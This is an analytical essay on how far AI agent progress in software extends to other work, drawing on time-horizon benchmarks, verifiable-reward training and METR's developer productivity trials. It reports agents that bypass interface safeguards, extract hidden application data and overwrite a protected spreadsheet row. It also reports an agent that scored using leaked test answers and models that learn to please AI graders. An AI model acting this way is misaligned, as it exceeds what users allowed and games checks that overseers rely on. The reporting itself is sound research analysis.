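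The index has no meaningful time horizon. When the Center for AI Safety grouped projects by how long they took a professional, success rates were flat or rose slightly with length. The models could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they finished some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

The same problem can arise within software. SWE-Lancer contains more than 1,400 Upwork jobs worth $1 million in total, according to *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025). OpenAI found that a job's price, a rough guide to its length, didn't predict success. If length doesn't predict difficulty even for paid software work, we can't simply convert METR's horizon into the length of office job an agent could do.

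### Hacking and physical work

Hacking is much closer to software than design or office work is. AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months for its hacking tasks is near the median in METR's study. On ExploitBench, a more recent, related test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the harder ExploitGym, Astra's success rate was 42.4% and Sol's 30.3%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards in the public product. It also built a version of ExploitBench using flaws from the previous three months, in case models had seen the older ones in training.

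These results show that progress extends to similar work, but they are weak evidence for the rest of premise 3. A hacking agent, like a programming agent, types commands, reads the output and gets quick feedback.

In physical work, by contrast, METR's note gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee. That is roughly 60 to 80 times shorter than its software horizon, similar to the gap for visual computer use. The note gives the coffee figure in a single line, so it is better treated as an illustration than a careful measurement. The record is longer for self-driving, where Tesla's 6-fold gain in three years implies a doubling time of about 14 months. But Tesla isn't the leading self-driving company, so its record may understate progress in the field.

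### Whether lagging fields are catching up

Scores in the lagging fields are rising. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 in September 2026. The Chinese financial site 中财网 presented this as a task-completion rate in *GPT-6Astra发布 AI加速替代数字劳动力* (2026), but the score includes partial credit. It is therefore comparable to Claude Opus 4.8's earlier partial-credit score of 54.8%, not its completion rate of 20.6%. The share of credit missed fell by about 40%, from 45.2% to 27.4%, in under three months.

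The comparison isn't exact, because testers use different settings, which can affect scores. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), for instance, used one model as the agent, the judge of open-ended results and the simulated user, while the original researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge and simulated user for every agent.

Progress on ordinary text tasks also looks broad. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI abilities jump suddenly in a few kinds of work or improve steadily across many. Experienced workers gave more than 60,000 ratings of AI performance on over 6,000 job tasks, and the results showed mostly broad, steady improvement. This supports the idea that a common ability underlies gains in different kinds of work. But the study included only text-based tasks that a language model could address, which leaves out the design, desktop and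 physical work where agents lag most.

Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research. In February 2026, Ho tried to automate his job there, and AI failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that by October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65% on a larger set of tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

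Lagging fields are therefore improving quickly, but it is unclear whether they are catching up with software. Judging that would require growth rates that can be compared, and these tests don't provide them. The Remote Labor Index has no time horizon, OSWorld 2.0 has existed only since June, and METR's software suite can no longer measure the strongest models. The choice of tasks may also exaggerate the gains, as it may in METR's suite.

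### Whether coding is enough

Some people reply that the gap between software and other work matters less than it seems, because an agent that can write programs can use those programs to do other work. It can edit a spreadsheet's file directly, generate an animation from a script, or call a website's programming interface without clicking a button.

Some evidence suggests that gains in software carry over to other work. The July agents on the Remote Labor Index were coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, with an added tool for controlling the screen, and they scored higher than any earlier agents. Brand and Burnham suspect that a coding scaffold would also do better on APEX-Agents than the benchmark's custom set of 79 tools, many of which wrap ordinary Python libraries. Much professional work also doesn't need a graphical interface. Agents' Last Exam has more than 1,000 tasks from 55 professional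 subfields, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). *OSWorld 2.0* reports that only 34% of the exam's public tasks list graphical software as the main tool.

OSWorld 2.0 tests this more directly because its agents could choose how to work. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, programming interfaces and files, while Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on these and 37% on the graphical interface.

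| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Partial score | 49.5% | 48.9% |
| Full completion | 13.0% | 18.2% |
| Tokens written per task | 37,000 | 150,000 |
| Cost per task | about $25 | about $34 |

The code-heavy approach earned the same partial credit with a quarter of the tokens, but it finished fewer tasks. In a purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited a workbook's underlying file and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases. When asked for a particular animated transition in a presentation, it produced a series of rendered images. The code ran in both cases but didn't do what the user had asked. The comparison doesn't prove that coding caused the lower completion rate, since the models differ in many other ways and *OSWorld 2.0* describes their strategies from one run each.

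Agents that work through code can also bypass safeguards that a user relies on. Across both models' runs, agents went around the visible interface in about a third of tasks and extracted hidden application data in about 14%. An employer might not accept work done this way even when the result is correct.

Coding ability carries over to other digital work, but it doesn't seem to be enough by itself. If it were, models that can do many hours of programming would already complete most office tasks that take under 45 minutes, and they don't. Some of the shortfall may disappear as agents learn to check their work in the application the user will open. Coding ability helps much less with physical work or with tasks such as testing a real-time game.

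Another version of the claim is that if coding agents can automate much of AI research, they could speed up progress in every field, including those where they are now weak. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* calls this a crux that needs testing, and notes that METR expects substantial automation of AI research but still measures other fields separately. This version requires premise 3 to hold only for AI research.

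## Work that can be checked automatically and work that cannot

Unlike a compiler, office software rarely flags an agent's mistakes. This suggests another way to divide up work, by whether a program can quickly check that a task was done properly. Agents may be good at such verifiable tasks in every field and much weaker at everything else.

This division exists within single jobs as well as between fields. When a programmer adds a feature, tests can check that it works, but not whether the next person will understand the code or whether the feature was worth adding. If agents are improving only at tasks that can be checked automatically, premise 3 fails even within software.

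### Training on tasks a program can grade

Once a language model has learned to predict text, developers improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. In reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, a program gives the reward, such as by running tests on code or comparing an answer with the known one. METR's January 2026 note on limitations cites the paper on R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as an example of this method.

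In a simple version, the model makes *N* attempts at a problem *x*. Attempt *y*ᵢ gets a reward *r*ᵢ of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Training then changes the model's parameters θ, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by

Δθ = η · (1/*N*) Σ (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) ∇ ln π(*y*ᵢ | *x*).

π is the probability that the model produces that attempt, ∇ gives the direction in which to move the parameters to raise it, *r̄* is the average reward, and η is the size of the step. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. The model becomes more likely to write what passed, although nobody has shown it how to solve the problem.

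If a model's attempts at a problem all pass or all fail, each reward equals the average and the parameters don't change. Training therefore works best on problems the model solves only some of the time, and developers need a steady supply of harder ones as the model improves. METR looks for similar tasks when it builds tests, since it mostly targets tasks that models may manage within a year or two.

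The reward depends only on what the program checks. A tangled fix that passes the tests gets the same reward as a clean one, so this training does not encourage code that other people can maintain.

The method also needs an enormous number of scores. If a developer wants 64 attempts at each of 100,000 problems, 6.4 million attempts must be scored. A program that takes a second per attempt could score them all in under two hours on a thousand machines. People who took ten minutes per attempt would need over a million hours. Some work can't be scored on this scale however much the developer spends, because success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction.

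### Why tests favour the same tasks

Evaluators have a smaller version of the same problem. METR launches about 1,000 runs to test one model, and reviewing each for half an hour would take 500 hours. Human graders also disagree with one another and may become stricter or more lenient over time, which makes it hard to compare this year's model with last year's.

Witkin quotes the original time-horizon paper as saying that automatic scoring restricts the format of a solution, which tends to make tasks less open-ended and reduce the need for sensible value judgments. The paper also acknowledges that none of its tasks involve working with other agents and that few require careful use of a limited resource. Naam calls the result a selection bias towards cut-and-dried tasks, even within computer science.

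Benchmarks can overstate ability because agents have trained on similar tasks, or because the automatic grader overlooks faults that a person would object to. Human graders can catch those faults, but they can't correct for narrow training unless they also grade tasks that no program could grade.

### When people grade the same work

METR's original paper found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Follow-up work in 2025 compared automatic scoring with holistic scoring, in which a person judges the work as a whole. METR reports that agents scored substantially lower under holistic scoring.

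In March 2026 METR published a further check, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, which the project's maintainers can merge into the main version or reject. They can reject a fix that passes SWE-bench's tests even when the tests are sound, which is a separate problem from flawed test suites.

The effect on a time horizon can be larger than the rejection rate suggests. Suppose reviewers accept a fraction *q* of the work that passes the tests, whatever the length of the task. The agent then produces acceptable work with probability *q* × *p*, where *p* is its chance of passing. Putting this into METR's curve gives a new 50% horizon of

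*h* × (2*q* − 1)^(1/β).

The table applies this to the original curve for Claude Opus 4.5, with its horizon of 289 minutes.

| Share of passing work that reviewers accept | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| All | 4 h 49 min |
| 90% | about 3 h 15 min |
| 75% | about 1 h 30 min |
| 60% | about 18 min |
| 50% or less | none |

The last row has no horizon because the agent would produce acceptable work no more than half the time, even on the shortest tasks. That is too pessimistic, since reviewers would probably accept nearly all of the passing work on very short tasks, where an answer is often either right or wrong. But the table shows that the 50% horizon depends heavily on the standard of acceptance, because METR's curve is so flat.

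Like errors in the human times, a stricter standard changes the doubling time only if it affects newer and older models differently. Reviewers might reject a larger share of newer models' work if those models attempt longer tasks with more room for bad design, or a smaller share if they write cleaner code.

Rejection is also a harsh measure of failure, because a fix that needs ten minutes of tidying is far more useful than one that doesn't work. Maintainers often ask human contributors for changes too, but SWE-bench gives an agent no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments. A fair comparison would include how often reviewers reject people's work and how much effort it takes to repair what they reject. But a maintainer's comments still count as human help, so an agent that needs several rounds of them is less autonomous than its test score implies.

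### The November 2026 update

METR's update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, added much longer tasks to the saturated suite, along with tasks that call for judgment.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that frontier models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, about a tenfold increase per year.

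That rate agrees well with METR's older measurements. The old suite put o1, from December 2024, at about 40 minutes. A 40-hour week is 60 times as long, so reaching it by GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026, 21 months later, takes 5.9 doublings, or one every 3.6 months.

Whether growth has sped up depends on which earlier estimate the new figure is compared with. Newsroom America gives the original chart's doubling time as four months, but METR estimated about seven in its 2025 paper, and four is closer to later estimates for recent models. In January 2026, METR estimated 2.9 months for models released since 2024 and 4.3 months for those released since 2023. The new figure lies between these two, so it is little evidence that growth has accelerated further or slowed much. Small differences are hard to interpret, though, because the tasks are different.

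According to Naam, Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, a similar horizon. This is only partly independent confirmation, because converting the index into hours relies on METR's earlier horizons.

The main weakness is that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, as Faisal notes, and an error confined to the long tasks would change the slope. If METR's estimates for week-long tasks are twice the true length, one of the 5.9 doublings since o1 is an error, and the doubling time becomes 4.3 months. If they are half the true length, it becomes 3.0 months. Horizons are growing quickly in either case, but such an error would be as large as the differences people cite as evidence of acceleration.

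### The judgment tasks

In one of the new tasks, a model has to design an AI evaluation that METR could use in its research, and METR's researchers score the design. According to Newsroom America, METR's employees found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

The same article reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Faisal also quotes both ratings, although the short description of his article says no model cleared the bar. Both accounts can be true if METR's bar is lower than the standard a design must meet before METR would use it. In that case, the models have improved a great deal at designing evaluations but have not yet produced one METR would use.

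Another task has models score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. METR (2026) had already used a test of this general kind when it examined Claude Opus 5.5 before release in September. It had ten business days and used five tasks. One was a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly, where a program can measure the result. Another, called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, came from a published dataset of conceptual arguments that have ratings attached. (METR drafted the summary of this evaluation, and Anthropic could review and edit it.)

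Human ratings make it possible to measure judgment, but a test that scores a model by how closely it agrees with raters can show that the model is worse than people, not that it is better. A model would lose points for noticing a flaw the raters had missed. The raters also disagree with one another, which limits how high any model can score.

The results don't give a growth rate either. The rating improved from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year, but nobody can convert that change into a doubling time or compare its size with a year's progress in coding. There are also few judgment tasks. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and he expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

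### A lasting limit or a lag

One reason to expect judgment to remain a weakness is that reinforcement learning needs many reliable scores, and tasks that require judgment provide few. The usual substitute is to have another language model grade the work, but then the model being trained learns to produce whatever the grader rates highly. Zvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* makes this complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra. He says it solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression soon after the release, though he says most of the feedback he saw was negative. If he is right, a new model can improve at checkable work while getting worse at following a user's intentions.

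The argument for a lag is that developers can train models to have better judgment. METR's staff scored evaluation designs, and a developer could pay experts to score thousands more and train a model to predict their scores. Some judgments can also be checked after a year, when people can see whether a research direction produced anything or whether maintainers had to rewrite a piece of code. These rewards are expensive and slow to collect, so judgment would still improve, but later than coding. The change in METR's ratings of evaluation designs and the high scores of AI models on GDPval's office documents are what one would expect on this view.

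GDPval also suggests that whether work can be checked automatically explains only part of agents' uneven performance, because most of its tasks would have been hard for a program to grade. Similarly, the agents in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) succeeded far more often at monitoring training runs than at writing code for the systems that run the company's models, even though tests can check much of what code does. A task's familiarity, the background it needs and the number of parts that must fit together may matter as much as whether a program can grade it.

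The existing evidence suggests that models' judgment lags behind their coding but isn't fixed at its current level, because models have improved at evaluation design, the judgment task on which METR has reported a change over time. This improvement doesn't show that judgment is catching up with coding. Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

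The size of the gap could matter a great deal for AI research. Suppose a fifth of the hours in a project go on judgments that agents can't make. Even if agents did everything else instantly, the project could go at most five times faster. If those judgments took half the hours, it could go at most twice as fast. Agents might get around some of this limit by testing ten ideas where a person would have had to choose one, as long as both the agents and the experiments are cheap.

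METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times and notes that the estimate covers the kinds of task that are easy to measure. The models may be improving more slowly at deciding which experiments are worth running.

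## What randomized trials of AI coding assistance show

A benchmark measures whether an agent can finish a task, but not how much faster people work with its help. Uplift, the change in human productivity caused by using AI, depends on what the same people would have done without AI, which nobody can observe directly. Comparing AI users with non-users doesn't reliably measure uplift, because people who are keen to use AI may have been more productive all along. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where early adopters of AI were submitting far more code than their colleagues even before they had the tools.

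A randomized trial assigns AI use to people or tasks by chance. If a coin flip determines whether AI is allowed on each task, the two groups of tasks are equally hard on average, so any difference in working time too large to be luck must come from AI. But the result applies only to the people and tasks in the trial.

### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 developers worked on open-source projects they knew well. On average, the developers had contributed to their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

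Each developer listed real issues that needed work, with a suggested maximum of two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that issue. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers submitted their finished work on each issue for their project's usual review and reported their total time, including time spent on changes the reviewer requested. Because the issues were chosen before the coin flip, producing longer code or splitting one job into several could not make AI look more helpful.

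Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with the equation

ln *T* = α + β·AI + δ·ln *F* + ε.

*T* is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is everything else. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1. The tasks where developers could use AI happened to be slightly harder, so comparing average times without adjusting for the forecast would have made AI look worse, with tasks taking 34% longer.

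The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts predicted larger savings, 39% among economists and 38% among machine learning experts. The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (about 0.6), so their error was about the effect of AI rather than about estimating in general.

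### Explanations for the slowdown

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five of them.

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they kept using it when it slowed them down.
- They already knew the code. The slowdown was larger on tasks of a kind they had done before.
- The projects were large and complicated, and developers reported that AI made stray changes in other parts of the code.
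- AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output.
- Much of what they knew about their project was unwritten, such as which odd-looking line must stay for compatibility with older versions.

These explanations are plausible but tentative, because the groups within the study were too small for reliable comparisons.

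The researchers also found evidence against several possible flaws in the trial. Some developers did not complete all their assigned tasks, which could have left harder tasks in the AI group, but those who completed all of theirs still showed a 21% slowdown. The slowdown was 25% based on screen recordings and 24% based on developers' own reports of their times on the same tasks. Developers rarely broke the rule against using AI, doing so in 3 of the 54 recordings where it applied.

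Lack of practice is harder to rule out. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. The one developer with more than 50 hours of experience worked faster with AI. But after publication, a second developer said he had understated his experience, and including his tasks cut the speed-up among experienced users from about 25% to roughly zero.

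People may also use AI for reasons other than speed. Some developers found that the work took less effort with AI, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. The lower effort could explain why they used a tool that slowed them down, but not why they thought it had made them faster.

Surveys are hard to trust because people's beliefs about how much AI helps them can differ from the measured effect. In a METR (2026) survey, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial. The survey covered different people and asked about value rather than time, so it doesn't contradict the trial, but it also isn't good evidence of how much AI's benefit has grown.

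### The attempted repeat

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten of the original developers returned, and METR recruited 47 more from a wider range of projects. They contributed more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Interval |
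|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero. Combining the two groups, with more weight on the more precise estimate, gives a time saving of about 6%, and the interval runs from a 17% saving to a 5% increase in time.

The change since the original trial is clearer. The ratio of time with AI to time without it was 1.19 for all 16 original developers and 0.82 for the ten who returned, a drop of 31%. Treating the two estimates as independent gives an interval of about 5% to 50% for that drop, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the ten who returned may not be typical of the original group.

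METR (2026) warns that these results are not reliable evidence of AI's current effect. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

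Measuring time had also become harder because some developers started an agent on one task and worked on another while they waited. If the agent runs for 50 minutes and the developer then spends 10 minutes checking its work, the task could count as 10 minutes or as an hour.

METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates. It considers the data only very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

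### How withheld tasks bias the estimate

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. With AI, six of them take 1 hour 54 minutes and the other four take half an hour. AI then cuts the total from 20 hours to 13.4, a saving of 33%.

If the developer withholds the four easily automated tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them by hand, the trial includes only the other six, and the measured saving is 5%. If the developer withholds two of the four, the measured saving is 22.5%. Randomization doesn't correct this, because it makes the AI and no-AI groups comparable only among the tasks that developers submit.

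METR may have missed larger savings on tasks that developers withheld from the study. One developer reported avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand, a saving of 90%. By the same arithmetic, if such tasks made up 5% of the new developers' work, measured in hours without AI, the true saving would be about 8% instead of 4%. If they made up 20%, it would be about 21%. METR knows roughly how many developers withheld tasks but not how much of their work they withheld, so it can't tell which figure is closer, though it thinks the problem affects only a minority of tasks and developers.

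Unfinished tasks introduce a different error. Suppose AI has no effect, and each group contains five one-hour tasks and five four-hour tasks, an average of 2.5 hours. If a developer skips three of the long tasks when AI isn't allowed, that group's average drops to under 1.9 hours, and AI appears to make tasks take 35% longer. Adjusting for the developers' forecasts corrects much of this error, but only if they foresaw which tasks would be long. In METR's repeat, one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group.

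Estimates of the time AI saves can also be too high if developers choose different work when they have it. Developers told METR that they favoured jobs that suit AI when they had agents. Epoch AI points out in its analysis of agent-written code that people without AI would build less or build differently. The hours needed to produce the same output without AI are therefore an upper limit on the time saved.

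### A trial without a no-AI group

METR has considered running shorter trials with higher pay, analyzing agents' transcripts, and assigning AI access by developer instead of by task. Assigning access by developer would stop developers from withholding tasks, but more of them would refuse to take part, because anyone in the no-AI group would have to give up AI entirely.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) reported a pilot that avoids both problems. Every participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

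Nobody had to work without AI, and nobody could choose which tasks to submit. But the design compares one model with another, so it can't show how much either improves on unaided work. The task is also easy to check automatically, so the speed-up might be much smaller on research that involves choosing what to work on.

### Other trials

Earlier trials mostly found that AI helped. Peng and colleagues asked developers to write a basic web server, and those with an AI assistant were about 56% faster. A trial by Paradis and colleagues found a 21% speed-up on coding tasks. These trials measured time on fixed tasks, as METR did, but the researchers made up the tasks, and the basic web server probably resembled much of the model's training data.

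Cui and colleagues ran field experiments on real work with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers with access to an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that weekly pull requests rose by 12.9 to 21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5 to 8.7% at Accenture. But these counts can go up because people divide the same work into smaller pieces.

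Less experienced developers gained the most in that study. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), senior developers who knew their code well sped up little or not at all. That fits METR's first trial, in which everyone was an expert on the code. The results conflict less than the headlines suggest, because newcomers doing simple tasks and maintainers working on old, complicated projects may benefit differently from AI.

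Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed this literature in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* and counted 187 measures of productivity or related outcomes. A single study typically uses five. They conclude that AI coding assistants can support productivity, but that the evidence doesn't yet allow simple conclusions that hold in every setting.

### Output at whole companies

Studies of companies' records follow more people for longer than trials do, but developers in these studies choose when to start using AI. In June 2025 the technology chief of the company He and colleagues studied set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

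That figure includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. He and colleagues prefer an estimate that compares each developer's output with their own earlier output and with that of colleagues in the same month. By that estimate, using AI multiplied output by about 1.46. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at about 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows as people gain experience with the tools. Nobody can say which estimate is right without randomization. The company was also an unusually favourable setting, with no limits on AI spending, so He and colleagues treat its gains as an upper bound rather than a typical result.

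Some of the gain was real additional work. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, whereas it would have shrunk if developers were splitting up their work to hit the target. But the effect in code projects started before 2022 was only about 12%, and not statistically significant, compared with 44% in newer ones. This resembles the METR trial's finding about old and complicated projects. Reviewers' workload doubled, and the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

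Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active person from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users today may be using AI privately. Autocomplete, which suggests code as people type, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work independently brought it to 180%.

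The gain was smaller for measures closer to the finished product. The number of projects a developer worked on rose 50%, and software releases rose 30%. More new apps appeared in online stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow. The researchers can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or people hadn't discovered them yet.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar pattern across 718 companies and traced it to code review. After companies adopted agents, developers wrote 30% more lines of code, but the number of completed features didn't change significantly, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026). TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average review time rose from about 7 days to 10.5.

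Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gain with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, meaning that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort at later stages such as review. Their model has several stages, but a single stage with equal weights shows the idea:

*Y* = (½*A*^−3 + ½*H*^−3)^(−1/3).

*A* is the amount of code, *H* is human effort on the work that follows coding, and *Y* is finished software. All three start at 1. The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. Raising *A* to 2.8, a 180% increase, raises *Y* to only 1.24. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise *Y* to only 1.26 unless *H* also grew.

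This is why an increase in the amount of code is weak evidence about output. Kwa (2026), for example, infers from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code that its researchers became more than twice as productive, but he has to assume that each line is as good and as concise as before.

### Assisted work and autonomous work

The size of an AI tool's uplift doesn't establish how autonomous the tool is. Autocomplete can't finish any task on its own, yet it raised commits by 40%. An agent that finishes long tasks alone may save an expert little time if checking its work takes nearly as long as doing the task.

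METR's finding that AI tools slowed developers down is compatible with its time-horizon chart, although people often cite it as evidence against the chart. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour, and the tasks in the trial took an average of two hours for developers who already knew the code. But METR bases its horizons on how long tasks take newcomers. If newcomers would have needed 5 to 18 times as long, as they did on METR's own code, the trial's tasks were 10 to 36 hours long by that measure, far beyond what the model could do. This is consistent with Becker and colleagues' preliminary tests, in which agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution by themselves but left out documentation, tests or required formatting.

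The trial is still evidence that benchmark scores don't measure how useful agents are at work. The experts who predicted a 38 or 39% time saving may have assumed that they do. The trial provides less evidence about growth, because it measures only one moment.

The repeat allows a rough check on how uplift grows with time horizon. One of the time-horizon paper's authors had guessed that doubling the horizon might speed up long tasks by only about 1.2 times. The best horizon rose by 1.2 doublings from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5, and by 2.3 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, so his guess implies a speed-up of 1.25 to 1.5 times. For the returning developers, the ratio of time with AI to time without it fell from 1.19 to 0.82, an improvement of about 1.45 times. The agreement may be luck, since the interval for that improvement runs from about 1.05 to 2, and the measured gain is probably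 too low because some tasks were withheld. But the figures are consistent with uplift that grows with benchmark scores, though much more slowly.

Trials also go out of date quickly. At METR's 89-day doubling time, time horizons grow about eightfold in nine months, which is little time to recruit developers, run a trial and publish it. Most tasks in the 2025 trial date from February and March of that year, so the 19% slowdown it found is poor evidence about agents in late 2026. The trial has also become harder to repeat, because fewer developers will agree to work without the tools now that they have improved.

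## What machine-learning engineering benchmarks say about automating AI research

Trials of coding assistants measure how much AI helps people who write software. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend on a stronger claim, that agents will soon do AI research with little human labour. Several tests provide evidence about that claim, each covering part of the research work.

### Which parts of research the tests cover

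A research project has roughly five parts: choosing a question, designing experiments that could answer it, writing the code, running the training while watching for faults, and interpreting the results. Researchers usually repeat these steps many times, since they often have to return to the design after an experiment fails.

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on past data-science competitions. RE-Bench, part of METR's time-horizon suite, gives them research engineering problems. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) has them replicate published papers. METR (2026) ran agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Anthropic measures how much faster its models can make a piece of training code. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the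 central question of an unpublished paper.

The table shows which parts of the work the agent has to do. "Partly" means that the agent decides what to try but learns from a fixed score whether the attempt worked.

| Test | Choose question | Design experiments | Write code | Run training | Interpret results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| MLE-bench, RE-Bench, NanoGPT speedrun, training-code task | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
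| Kirgis and colleagues' test | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of them tests whether an agent can choose a good question. METR's evaluation-design task comes closer.

### Kaggle competitions

MLE-bench tests AI agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. One competition is to predict how quickly mRNA vaccines degrade. For each competition, the agent gets the description, the data, a graphics processor and 24 hours, and submits a file of predictions. A program scores the file and works out where it would have ranked among the human entrants. The headline figure is the share of attempts that would have won a medal. A bronze medal requires a place in the top 40% when fewer than 250 teams entered and the top 10% when 1,000 or more did, so most human teams do not win a medal.

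In 2024 the best agent on OpenAI's *MLE-bench*, OpenAI's o1-preview in a scaffold written for Kaggle, won a medal in 16.9% of attempts. Scores on the public leaderboard have since risen considerably. The leaderboard groups competitions by how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding time spent training models.

| Competitions | Best agent, October 2024 | Best agent without known leaks, February 2026 |
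|---|---|---|
| Under 2 hours | 36% | 80% |
| 2 to 10 hours | 8% | 58% |
| Over 10 hours | 12% | 42% |
| All | 17% | 61% |

One agent scored 78%, but its developers acknowledged that it used leaked test answers. OpenAI lists four competitions whose files reveal answers. They make up 5.3% of the benchmark, so they could account for at most a third of that agent's 16-point lead.

Better models are only part of the reason for the rise. Famou-Agent scored 44% in October 2025, and a new version scored 60% eleven weeks later with the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the same 24-hour limit. Scores also depend on how many attempts an agent gets. *ScienceFlow* (2026) describes an agent that won a medal in 54 of the 75 competitions (72%), counting the best of three runs. Earlier, o1-preview's score doubled to 34.1% when it got eight attempts.

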